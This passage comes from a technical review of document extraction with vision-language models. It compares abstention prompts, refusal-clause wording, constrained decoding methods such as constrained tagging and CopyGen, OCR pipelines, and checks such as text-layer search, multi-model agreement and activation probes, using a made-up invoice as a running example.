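where TP counts correct answers, FP wrong answers and FN mistaken abstentions. A model that always abstains gets a UAC of 100% and an AAC of 0%.

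The standard prompt did not mention abstaining. The "extreme" version warned that wrong answers could have terrible consequences and that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for the model's mistakes, and it told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure.

| Model | Questions | UAC, standard | UAC, extreme | AAC, standard | AAC, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exam | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
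| GPT-5 | Exam | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Exam | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Documents | 17.0% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | Documents | 2.0% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Documents | 3.6% | 37.9% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues highlight Claude's jump from 1% to 41% on exam questions. The gains were larger on documents, which are more relevant to extraction. They report that accuracy fell by 1% to 5%, but GPT-5's fell by 6.5 points on the exam questions, and Qwen's rose by 1.6 points on the documents.

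If Claude's document rates applied to 1,000 invoices, 100 of them with an empty purchase-order box, the extreme clause would cut invented purchase-order numbers from 83 to 29 and lose about 24 correct values from the other 900 invoices. Most accounts departments would accept that, although 29 invented numbers is still a lot.

The threats in the extreme clause may be unnecessary. The clause also gave the model permission to say "I Don't Know", and the researchers did not test that permission alone. They tested another prompt, without threats, that asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, and they counted answers scored 3 or less as abstentions. With this prompt, GPT-5 reached a UAC of 58.6% on documents and an AAC of 61.7%, both slightly better than with the extreme clause. The researchers chose the cut-off of 3 using the same questions, which inflates the result a little.

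Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help by itself. Claude's UAC on documents was 15.7% with such a prompt and 17.0% without it. When the prompt told Claude to work out which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer, its UAC rose to 82.8%, but its AAC fell from 67.3% to 46.4%. Of the prompts tested here, this one is closest to a "quote the evidence" clause. On exam questions, the same prompt raised the UAC to 62.8% and slightly improved the AAC.

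The effect was similar when a second model call checked each answer and overrode it if the evidence seemed insufficient. Claude's UAC on documents reached 85.2%, but its AAC fell to 46.2%.

Some of MM-AQA's unanswerable questions also differ from a blank field. For some, MM-AQA changed numbers on the page and counted any answer as a failure, even an exact copy of the changed number, which would be correct in extraction. For others, it left the evidence intact and added a note that contradicted it. With the extreme clause and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 37.6% of the questions with a contradictory note and on 86.4% of those with evidence removed, which are more like missing values.

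### The wording and position of a refusal clause

A model can also refuse without detecting that anything is missing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) investigated this by comparing three refusal clauses on three small open models, using 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images.

The evidence clause was an instruction to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general clause was an instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered", without giving a reason. The safety clause was an instruction to refuse only harmful requests and answer everything else normally. None of the questions was harmful, so the safety clause should have made no difference.

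The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused, with the clause placed before and then after the question.

| Model | No clause | Evidence clause | General clause | Safety clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9, 33.3 | 55.3, 47.0 | 27.1, 24.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4, 57.3 | 57.4, 45.0 | 32.9, 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0, 79.9 | 56.2, 62.0 | 33.1, 32.3 |

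The evidence clause raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. But for the smallest model, the vague general clause worked better than the specific one, and even the safety clause nearly doubled the refusal rate. That model seems to have responded partly to the mention of refusing. A null clause might likewise make a small model leave fields blank even when the page has a value for them.

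Refusal rates also depended on where the clause was placed. Both InternVL3 models refused more often when the evidence or general clause came before the question, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused more often when it came after. Moving a clause switched 14% to 24% of questions from an answer to a refusal or the reverse. A developer who changes models therefore needs to retest the prompt.

In up to 9% of cases, the response combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. Extraction software could keep the answer and drop the refusal. Supervised fine-tuning increased refusals further, to 88% to 95% of the questions without any clause, but it also increased the share of these mixed responses, to as much as 31%.

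These results are a limited guide to document prompts. About a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, unlike any invoice field. Every question in the clause comparison is unanswerable, so Suresh and colleagues could not measure how many good answers the clauses would suppress.

### Prompts that supply a value or presuppose one

A prompt can also cause errors. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to describe more objects than a photograph contained, such as "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. The number in the prompt was one to five higher than the true count.

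| Model | Repeated the false number | Gave the true number |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% | 38% |
| Janus-Pro | 64% | 31% |

When an image had two to four objects, the models usually did not repeat the false number. With more than four, they repeated it in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and one model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. These errors occurred even though the researchers had kept only images that the model counted correctly when asked directly.

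The models were also less confident in their counts of larger groups. Two of the three repeated the false count more often when they were less confident in the true one (correlations of 0.37 and 0.46), but the correlation was weak in LLaVA-OneVision (0.1).

The researchers traced much of the problem to a few attention heads. Replacing the output of three to ten heads with its average cut how often the models repeated the false number to between 1% and 10%, and raised the share of correct counts to between 71% and 78%. Disabling the same heads also made the models copy false colours from prompts less often. The models therefore often had the right information but followed the wording of the prompt instead.

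The study covered counting and colour, not documents, but extraction prompts can also state a wrong value. Suppose a clerk asks a model to "list the items that make up the total of 1,285.40" when the invoice total is 1,284.50. The model may repeat the clerk's figure, and if confidence has the same effect when the model reads text, a faint total would make this more likely. A worked example in the prompt carries a similar risk because it contains a plausible invoice number from a different invoice.

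SAP's prompt avoids this by filling its sample response with empty strings and placeholders such as "QUANTITY" and "MATERIAL CODE". A model could copy those too, but software or a clerk would notice.

Presupposing that a value exists is harder to avoid, because every field name in a schema implies one. If the purchase-order box is empty, "What is the purchase-order number?" has the same flaw as Oamen and colleagues' questions about chart elements that did not exist. Asking "Is there a purchase-order number, and if so, what is it?" at least lets the model truthfully answer no, and a schema that allows null does the same for a list of fields. These studies did not measure the effect of either approach.

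### Schemas, examples and instructions together

*OCR or Not?* states in its abstract that better schemas, examples and instructions improve extraction. The evidence is one comparison with one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received only page images. After analysing the models' errors, the SAP researchers rewrote the prompt to stress accuracy and checking, tightened the format rules and clarified the field descriptions. F1 rose from 87.3 to 89.1 on supply-chain documents and from 66.4 to 68.6 on finance documents.

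The researchers made all three changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to those gains of about two points. They also report results on the two datasets whose errors had guided the changes, so the improvement may be smaller on new documents. The claim about examples has even less support. The published prompt contains a sample of the output format but no example of a document with its extracted values, and the researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that they did not systematically validate the use of examples.

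A higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean more exact copying. A clearer field description could lead the model to change a printed "002" to the "2" in SAP's reference answer, which would raise the score but make the answer less faithful to the page. That may be the right outcome for a company with its own conventions, but the higher score would reflect closer adherence to the schema rather than more exact copying.

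The refined prompt also includes an odd instruction to "encourage the model to double-check its outputs", which sounds like advice for the person writing the prompt. Gemini still did better with the refined prompt, so either the line did no harm or the other changes outweighed it.

VAREX is a clearer case of an instruction failing. Its prompt told models to return extracted values, "not the schema itself", but two small models still echoed the schema in much of their output. Both did far better once the researchers simplified the schemas.

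### Measured effects and custom

The evidence is strongest for giving the model permission to decline. This raised abstention in every model that Madhusudhan and colleagues tested, usually with a small loss of correct answers. Suresh and colleagues also found that it raised abstention, using different models and wording. The evidence for the no-correction clause is weaker and comes from two small models and one set of artificial pages.

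Support for the other clauses comes mostly from custom rather than tests. "Use only the document" appears in both SAP prompts, so comparing them can't show its effect. Barzelay and colleagues included the null clause in their standard prompt and did not try removing it, and their schemas mostly cover boxes that contain a value. Gardella and colleagues' instruction to mark unreadable text as illegible often failed, but they had no run without it, so we can't tell whether it helped a little. "Copy exactly" and clearer field descriptions were among several measures that worked together, but neither was tested separately.

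These clauses add little to the prompt and are probably harmless, so there is little reason to remove them. The no-correction clause, however, may add errors to clean pages. Before relying on it, a user should run the same documents with and without it, include some ordinary pages, and count restored words separately from other mistakes.

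## Can copying be enforced by the decoder or by a text layer?

The decoder, the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, can rule out "Paints", whereas an instruction in the prompt can only make it less likely. Many developers already constrain the decoder, but usually only to get well-formed output.

### What constrained JSON guarantees

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, promises responses that follow the developer's JSON schema, so the model cannot omit a required field or choose a value outside a fixed list. Google offers the same guarantee, which its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) calls important for data extraction. According to OpenAI, the output can still break the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit partway through.

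The guarantee covers the form of the output. It would prevent the trailing commas that spoiled 20 outputs in the February ExtractBench, but if the schema defines the total as a string, 1,284.50, 1,070.42 and 9,999.99 are all valid. In an example from *Structured outputs*, Google's guide to the Gemini feature, a recipe's "Finally, stir in the chocolate chips" becomes "Stir in the chocolate chips" in the sample output. This change is harmless, but the schema would not have blocked a harmful one.

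A schema can also make it harder for a model to abstain. If it requires a string for the purchase-order number, the model cannot return null for an empty box. Google's recipe schema makes the preparation time optional, and the sample output leaves it out because the recipe doesn't give one.

Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, found that a JSON constraint does little for copying. They asked language models to list items from a text, each with a short quotation showing its source. Without a constraint, 8.5% of the items had a quotation that did not occur in the text, compared with 9.2% when a grammar enforced the JSON format. The grammar reduced unusable output from 0.54% to 0.01%, but it changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points in either direction.

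### Masking tokens on an invoice

To enforce copying, the decoder needs the text of the document as well as the schema. Suppose the text layer at the foot of the Halcyonn Paynts invoice is:

Subtotal 1,070.42 Tax 214.08 Total 1,284.50

A simple rule is that the answer must be an unbroken piece of this text. At each step, the software finds every place in the text where the output so far appears and allows only the tokens that follow it. The table assumes that the model splits 1,284.50 into the tokens "1,", "284" and ".50".

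| Output so far | Allowed next | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Any token in the text | "PO", "9" |
| 1, | "070", "284" or stop | "234", "285" |
| 1,284 | ".50" or stop | ".00", ".05" |
| 1,284.50 | Stop | Everything else |

The software then shares out the probability among the allowed tokens. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability is

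p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A,

for tokens in A, and 0 for all others. Suppose that after "1,284" the model gives ".00" a probability of 0.60, ".50" 0.30 and stopping 0.02. An ordinary decoder would probably return 1,284.00. With the mask, only ".50" and stopping remain, and ".50" gets 0.30/0.32, or 94%.

The table also shows two errors that the mask allows. After "1,", the model can continue with "070" and return the subtotal. It can also stop after "1,284" and omit the pence. Requiring answers to begin and end at a space would prevent the second error but not the first.

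A standard schema cannot require values to be copied from the document, because the developer writes the schema before the document arrives. Štulc and Drchal point out that a grammar fixed in advance cannot require the output to reproduce an arbitrary input. The software therefore has to build a new constraint for each document.

### Constrained tagging

If a value occurs twice in a document, an exact copy does not show which occurrence the model meant. Štulc and Drchal solve this by having the model reproduce the whole text and put labelled tags around the answers. On the invoice, it would copy the line above and wrap 1,284.50 in tags with the label "total". The decoder enforces the copying as follows:

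1. Before starting, the software arranges the model's vocabulary in a tree according to the bytes (the units in which computers store text) that make up each token.
2. At each step, it follows the remaining text through the tree and collects every token that matches the beginning. If "284.50" remains, the tokens "2", "28" and "284" could all qualify.
3. It also allows the start of a tag wherever one may open or close. Inside a tag, it allows only labels from the user's list.
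4. It blocks every other token, and the model chooses from the rest.
5. It moves its place in the text forward and repeats. The model can finish only after copying everything.

Working with bytes lets a tag open or close in the middle of a word, even within a token. If a model reasons before answering, the constraint applies only once the answer begins.

The researchers tested six open-weight models on six text datasets, with tasks such as finding names, grammar mistakes and answers to legal questions. Of 255,312 constrained outputs, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the input. None of these contained a copying error; the model had either never finished its reasoning or run out of tokens. In a direct comparison without the constraint, the same prompts produced text that differed from the input in 34.6% of outputs. The constraint did not measurably slow the models.

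The legal dataset is the most similar to document extraction. It has 1,206 questions about legal passages, and half of the questions are not answered by their passage. The F1 scores in the table measure character overlap between the marked text and the reference. For the last column, the model returned a list of answers with quotations instead of reproducing the passage.

| Model | Tagging, constrained | Tagging, unconstrained | List with quotations |
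|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.5 | 56.0 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B, light reasoning | 51.8 | 52.9 | 33.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, light reasoning | 42.9 | 40.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 41.8 | 46.4 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, no reasoning | 11.2 | 2.1 | 38.6 |

Every answer in the first column is an exact copy of part of the passage, yet the best score is 55.5. The constraint helped Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model, because 99% of its unconstrained outputs did not match the passage. Across the eight other combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average score was 45.0 with the constraint and 45.6 without it. In most of the remaining errors, the models chose the wrong text. They marked 138 characters on average, while the reference answers averaged 63.

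Constrained tagging requires access to the model's token scores at every step, so it does not work with commercial services that return only text. Reproducing the whole document also takes time. On the legal passages, models without reasoning generated 3.6 times as many tokens when tagging as when listing answers.

### CopyGen

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, take a less rigid approach. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who built ExtractBench.) Their system, CopyGen, lets the model write freely until it appears to be copying from the source. Three small trained networks then make one decision each:

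1. **When to copy.** The software measures the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. Once the run reaches five tokens, the first network decides whether to start copying.
2. **How far to copy.** The second network proposes a length, and the software takes that many tokens from the source.
3. **How much to accept.** The model scores the proposed tokens one by one. For each token x, the software calculates a margin, Δ = score(x) − the highest score of any other token. The third network adds a correction b, between −8 and +8. The software accepts tokens until it reaches one for which Δ + b is zero or less.

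As a made-up example, suppose the model is copying R7K-41830-Q and scores a 7 slightly above the 1 in the source, so that Δ is −0.2. A correction of +1.5 raises Δ to 1.3, and the software keeps the 1. After the final Q, the source continues with the word "Date", and Δ is 0.3, so the model would copy that too. A correction of −1.0 lowers Δ to −0.7, and the copying stops. In a real example from the paper, the model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" inside a random key, and the correction restored the capital P.

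The researchers tested three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over the models. "Masking" is a rule-based decoder that allows only continuations found in the source, and "fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the model itself on the task.

| Text to copy | Plain | Masking | CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
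| Contract clauses | 13.7 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Passages from research papers | 62.3 | 62.5 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Program code | 76.9 | 89.4 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| Average | 51.9 | 51.6 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

Zhang, Gao and colleagues conclude that exact copying needs explicit control during decoding. CopyGen did better than fine-tuning on the random keys, which supports this conclusion. On contracts, however, fine-tuning raised the score from 13.7 to 95.0, while CopyGen raised it only to 23.6. This suggests that most of the contract errors were in choosing which clauses to return and how to format them.

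Masking did no better than plain decoding on average. The paper's explanation is that a simple rule cannot determine where the requested text begins and ends. Masking also failed on every contract, because the clauses had to go inside JSON strings. A likely reason is that JSON represents line breaks and quotation marks differently from the source. A copying rule used with JSON output has to allow for these differences.

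CopyGen is also less suited to invoices than to long passages. Copying can start only after the model has written five matching tokens by itself, and by then it may already have got a short date or total wrong. The training carries over unevenly to new kinds of document. When the researchers excluded the kind of text being tested from training, Qwen3-8B still gained 14 points on code and 8 on research papers, but nothing on contracts.

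Stronger models may need CopyGen less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, copied 99.2% of the random keys correctly without it, but only 56.0% of the contract clauses.

### An exact copy of the wrong text

Both systems copy from text, so a scanned invoice first needs OCR. Neither team tested its system on OCR output. If the OCR software misreads a total of 1,284.50 as 1,234.50, a constrained decoder will copy the wrong total and block the correct one, even if the model can read the correct one in the image.

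The next table applies a strict copying constraint to the five failures on the Halcyonn Paynts invoice.

| Failure | If the text layer is correct | If the text layer has errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Impossible | The decoder copies the OCR software's misreading |
| Rewriting | Impossible | The decoder copies any spelling the OCR software changed |
| Invention | Impossible, but a wrong-field answer may replace it | The decoder copies anything the OCR software invented |
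| Wrong-field answer | Possible | Possible |
| Paraphrase | Rounding is impossible, but shortening is not | The same |

The decoder cannot produce PO-20419 for the empty purchase-order box, because that string is not in the text. It can still produce R7K-41830-Q, which is in the text, so the model needs a way to return null. The decoder can also shorten "Halcyonn Paynts Ltd" to "Halcyonn", which is an exact copy of part of the name.

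The second column applies best to PDFs exported directly from accounting software, which normally contain the exact text. For scans, the choice of OCR system matters because many systems sold as OCR are now VLMs, and some, such as olmOCR-2-7B, rewrite the text they read. A decoder that copies from olmOCR's output would preserve its "corrections".

### Product identifiers in 150 real documents

Lee and colleagues compared the two designs on 150 PDF documents about product compliance. Each system had to list every Amazon product identifier in each document. The identifiers are random strings of ten letters and digits, such as B0CNSR37BD. In the pipelines, an OCR system transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the identifiers from the text. The other models worked directly from the page images. An identifier counted only if every character was right.

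| System | Setting | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Pipeline | 99.1% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Pipeline | 98.4% |
| docTR | Pipeline | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Direct | 93.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Pipeline | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | Pipeline | 91.9% |
| Tesseract | Pipeline | 86.4% |
| Gemma4-E2B | Direct | 77.6% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Pipeline | 74.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | Direct | 68.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Direct | 47.5% |
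| Qwen3-VL-4B | Direct | 35.3% |

The median was 93.5% for the pipelines and 68.6% for the direct models. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the pipelines' separation of reading from understanding. But the pipelines also used a much stronger model for the second step, while the direct systems were all small open models. The researchers did not test Claude on the page images or the small models on the OCR text, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to OCR.

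Five of the seven OCR systems are VLMs, so the results are not a comparison of traditional OCR with VLMs either. The two traditional programs did not stand out. The paper places both in the upper half of the pipelines, but Tesseract came sixth of seven. Qwen3.5-4B, working alone from the images, beat four of the seven pipelines.

Lee and colleagues also report that systems that handled random letters in FaithC4 worse did worse here, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Some of that correlation reflects the difference between pipelines and direct models. Within the seven pipelines and within the five direct models, it is about −0.6, which could easily be due to chance with so few systems.

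### OCR text alongside the page images

A fairer test gives the same model the same images, with and without the text. *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,346 questions about 1,173 documents. For each question, a search program selected 16 pages, which included all the necessary ones in all but two cases. Qwen3-VL-2B answered first from the page images alone, then from the same images plus the 16 blocks of OCR text that shared the most words with the question.

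The OCR text raised accuracy from 35.0% to 50.6% on questions about one page, and from 15.3% to 28.7% on questions that combined two pages. The exact text from the original files roughly doubled these gains, so OCR errors and broken-up lines removed about half of the possible benefit. GPT-5.4 judged the answers against the reference and could accept different wording, so the paper's "strict" accuracy does not measure verbatim copying.

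The researchers then presented the same evidence in other ways. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the page images alone.

| Added to the page images | One-page questions | Two-page questions |
|---|---|---|
| All the OCR text from the 16 pages | +22.1 | +17.9 |
| The 16 selected blocks as OCR text | +16.5 | +14.1 |
| The 16 selected blocks as image crops | +15.2 | +12.3 |
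| Red boxes around the 16 blocks on the pages | −3.0 | +0.5 |

The crops contained no machine-readable text and had the same pixel density as the pages, but they gave about 90% of the benefit of the selected OCR text. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model could read the evidence but could not find it among 16 dense pages. This explanation is convincing for most of the gain. OCR was still needed, though, because the software used the OCR text to choose which blocks to crop.

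Five other open models also did better when given the exact text. In the Qwen3-VL family, the gain on one-page questions shrank from 36 points for the 2B model to 23 for the 8B model. The largest models tested had only about 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the gain disappears in leading commercial models.

The benefit also depended on the kind of evidence. On MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of long documents with many charts, the added text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the evidence was ordinary text and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was a chart or figure. These effects nearly cancelled out across the 838 answerable questions, where accuracy rose from 22.0% to 22.3%. Questions involving tables gained only 1.9 points, so added text may help less with invoices, where much of the information is in tables and a plain transcript can lose the columns.

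Extra text did little to prevent invented answers. On 244 questions whose answers were not in the documents, the share handled correctly rose from 4.1% to 9.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The text also doesn't help much if it comes from the wrong pages. Removing the pages with the answer cut the gain on one-page questions from 14.9 to 4.3 points. Text from an unrelated document gave no detectable benefit.

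### Do strong models still need OCR?

*OCR or Not?* reaches a different conclusion from its test on SAP's business documents, which is that powerful models may not need OCR. Adding OCR text to the page images changed the average F1 of the three main Gemini models, Amazon Nova Pro and GPT-4o by between −1.2 and +0.9 points. (For GPT-4o, this uses an image-only average of 72.2, calculated from its two dataset scores, because the printed average of 70.1 doesn't match them.)

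The OCR text also made almost no difference to the two Llama 4 models. It helped the remaining four, adding about 4.5 points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.3 for Pixtral Large and 21.4 for Claude 3 Opus. Pixtral and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the OCR text alone, without the image. It is therefore hard to predict from a model's general reputation whether it needs OCR. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the smallest commercial models tested, scored nearly three points higher without the OCR text than with it.

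The paper's best image-only score, 78.9, is weaker evidence against OCR than it seems, because Gemini 1.5 Pro reached it with an improved prompt, while the OCR results it beat used the original prompt.

The two studies tested different tasks, which helps explain why their conclusions differ. Xia and colleagues tested small models that had to find a passage among 16 pages, and searchable text makes that easier. The SAP test mostly required models to assign values to the right fields and table rows, which depends on layout. SAP's own OCR engine kept some of the layout by adding spaces, but the models still confused fields more often when they had its output. In both studies, models that read images well gained less from the text.

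Image resolution may also have affected the results. Xia and colleagues give the token count for a page at 512 by 512 pixels. If the models received pages of that size, an A4 sheet had only about 50 dots per inch, the resolution at which Qwen3-VL 8B lost much of its accuracy on the VAREX forms. The success of the crops shows that much of the text was still legible, but sharper pages might have reduced the benefit of OCR.

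None of these studies compared a leading model from late 2026 with and without a text layer on verbatim extraction. For now, whether to supply a text layer depends on the documents. If a PDF contains its original text, there is little reason to make a model read the characters from an image. For a long scanned report, OCR text is likely to help the model find the right passage. For a one-page scanned invoice with a complicated table, a strong model may do as well or better with the image alone.

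A model could also use the image to choose the field and return its position, and software could then copy the characters from the text layer. The old span readers worked this way, but without seeing the layout. If the text layer were exact, the main remaining risk would be choosing the wrong field, but a text layer produced by OCR could contain misread digits, which the software would copy.

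## Can a wrong value be caught before it is used?

A check on a finished answer needs information from outside that answer, such as the text of the page, a second reading, or a rule that the true value must satisfy. The table shows the results of seven checks on the five faulty answers from the Halcyonn Paynts invoice, assuming that the text layer is exact and that a clerk looks at any page region the model returns.

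| Check | R7K-47830-Q (misreading) | Halcyon Paints Ltd (rewriting) | PO-20419 (invention) | 1,070.42 (wrong field) | 1,285 (paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the text layer | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Clerk views the region | Needs close reading | Needs close reading | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Repeated runs | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
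| Different models | Often | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| Arithmetic rule | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Format rule | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Probe of internal activations | Possibly | Doubtful | Possibly | Possibly | Doubtful |

### Text searches and fixed rules

Searching the text layer for an extracted value takes little compute and works with any model, but it doesn't catch values taken from the wrong field or shortened names such as "Halcyonn". If the text layer comes from OCR, the search can also flag correct values because the OCR text may not contain them, as is the case for at least 13% of the DocVQA test questions.

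The arithmetic rule for this invoice is that subtotal plus tax must equal the total (1,070.42 + 214.08 = 1,284.50). A returned total of 1,070.42 breaks the rule, although the rule doesn't identify which of the three amounts is wrong. If the supplier had misprinted the total as 1,284.05, a faithful copy would break the rule, but a total that the model had "repaired" to 1,284.50 would pass. *DiploMat* showed that models make such repairs to handwritten equations.

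Format rules test only whether a value has the right shape. The wrong invoice number R7K-47830-Q fits the expected pattern as well as the true one does. But a rule that allows only Latin letters would catch the Greek capitals in SAP's product code, which a clerk could not tell apart from Latin ones by eye. Some identifiers contain check digits. An international bank account number, converted to digits in a set way, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, and changing any single digit breaks this. Most invoice numbers have no check digits, but software can look up a purchase-order number in the company's list of open orders.

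### Why agreement can mislead

Repeating a run exposes errors that vary between runs, but it rarely exposes an error that the model makes nearly every time. In the earlier made-up example, the model gave the printed spelling "Paynts" a probability of 20%, the altered spelling "Paints" 80%, and the correct invoice number 98%. The table shows what happens if the software samples five answers independently from those probabilities.

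| Value | Correct in one run | Correct by majority of five | All five agree | Correct when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R7K-41830-Q | 98% | 99.99% | 90% | Over 99.99% |
| Halcyonn Paynts | 20% | 6% | 33% | 0.1% |

Voting almost eliminates the misread digit but makes the error in the supplier's name more likely. When all five runs agree on the name, they are almost certainly all wrong, because five runs are 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely to all return the wrong "Paint" as the correct "Paynt". If the software always picks the most likely token, every run normally gives the same answer, so voting doesn't help.

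Comparing the outputs of different models is a better check because the models are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) scores OCR output by how closely the models agree, on the assumption that they agree more when their readings are correct. The paper reports a 42.1% improvement in F1 over asking a VLM to judge the output.

The assumption that different models make different errors fits invention fairly well: the models guessed differently at illegible text in the Uruguayan archive. It fits rewriting less well, since every model that restores a misspelled word to its usual form returns the same string. Two VLMs that learned "Paints" from similar training text can both return it in place of a misspelling. A traditional OCR program is more useful as a second check here. Tesseract never restored a scrambled word in FaithC4, though its ordinary recognition errors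 would send some correct values to a clerk.

### Probes for OCR errors

A model's internal activations may contain signs of an error that its answer does not show. In November 2025, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to find such signs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Their best method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and the software records the internal vector for each answer token at every layer. It averages these into one vector per layer.
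2. For each layer, the researchers train a probe to predict from that vector whether the answer is right.
3. They keep the five layers whose probes do best on a separate validation set.
4. For a new answer, the five probes vote. If fewer than three predict that the answer is right, the system abstains.

A second method replaces the vectors with the attention that the answer tokens give to the image.

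The researchers used four datasets. OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions on reading text, including documents and field extraction. SEED-Bench-2-Plus covers charts, maps and web pages, HierText covers text in scenes and documents, and EgoTextVQA consists of videos. The researchers used 60% of each dataset's questions for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The main measure, abstention accuracy, is the share of answers that were either correct and passed or wrong and held back. The alternatives included the average probability of the answer's tokens, the similarity between five sampled answers, and a version of the VLM fine-tuned to judge answers. The next table converts the published OCRBench v2 scores for Qwen into counts per 1,000 answers, with each partly correct answer counted as a fraction.

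| Check | Abstention accuracy | Passed | Wrong among those passed | Held back | Right among those held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 66.5% | 233 | 62 | 767 | 272 |
| Repeated runs | 67.7% | 163 | 22 | 837 | 301 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 76.8% | 414 | 101 | 586 | 131 |
| Probes | 78.9% | 411 | 90 | 589 | 121 |

Qwen got only 44% of these questions right, so a system that always abstained would score 56%. The probes did much better than that and somewhat better than the judge. But 90 of the 411 answers they passed were wrong, which is far too many for a system used to pay invoices.

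Yao and colleagues report that the probes improved abstention accuracy by an average of 7.6% over the best alternative. The lead over each model's best alternative was smaller in percentage points, at 2.8 for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The lead over token probability, the usual confidence score, was 8.1 and 6.7 points. These averages are approximate because the two methods were probably not scored on the same answers. On two of the datasets, the published scores imply a different error rate for the answers used to test each method.

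Probes also need training examples similar to the documents they will check. Probes trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus got 50.1% of decisions right on OCRBench v2, compared with 78.9% for probes trained on OCRBench v2 itself. Comparing repeated runs usually worked better than using probes when results were averaged over datasets the probes had not seen.

The researchers also trained probes on HierText and tested them after covering text with white boxes, adding noise, asking about nonexistent text, or starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Average abstention accuracy was 82.5%. This result is encouraging for stained or empty fields, but almost any answer about covered or nonexistent text is wrong, so a probe that withheld every answer would also score well in those cases.

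Rewriting may be harder to detect with a probe, because the scrambled words that Qwen3-VL-4B restored in Lee and colleagues' probe were mostly those that had changed its internal state least. A probe may also miss paraphrases, because one trained on lenient scores is trained to count a shortened name as correct. Like constrained tagging, probes don't work with commercial services that return only text.

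### A correct answer with the wrong location

A model can return a box showing where it found the value, which saves a clerk from searching the page. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether those boxes are right. It has 10,535 test questions, each with one supporting element, such as a paragraph or table. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover.

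The table gives results for the pages taken from DocVQA. The last two columns are differences between the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Model | Answer right | Box right | Both right | Only the answer right | Only the box right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.7% | 14.6% | 10.8% | 57% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.9% | 41.8% | 29.3% | 44% | 13% |
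| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 61.9% | 75.3% | 44.1% | 18% | 31% |

Without extra training, the most common error is a correct answer with a wrong box, so rejecting every answer with a wrong box would discard most of the correct values. Giving Qwen3-VL-32B the correct answer along with the question improved its ability to locate the evidence only slightly, raising its average F1 across the seven sources from 44.2 to 46.8.

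Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set raised Qwen3-VL-8B's box score fivefold on these pages, but its answer accuracy fell by about six points. InternVL3.5-8B's answer accuracy fell by 19 points, from 70.3% to 51.4%. A correct box is weak evidence that the value inside it is right. When the fine-tuned Qwen model gave a correct box, about 59% of its answers were right, no better than the 62% for all its answers.

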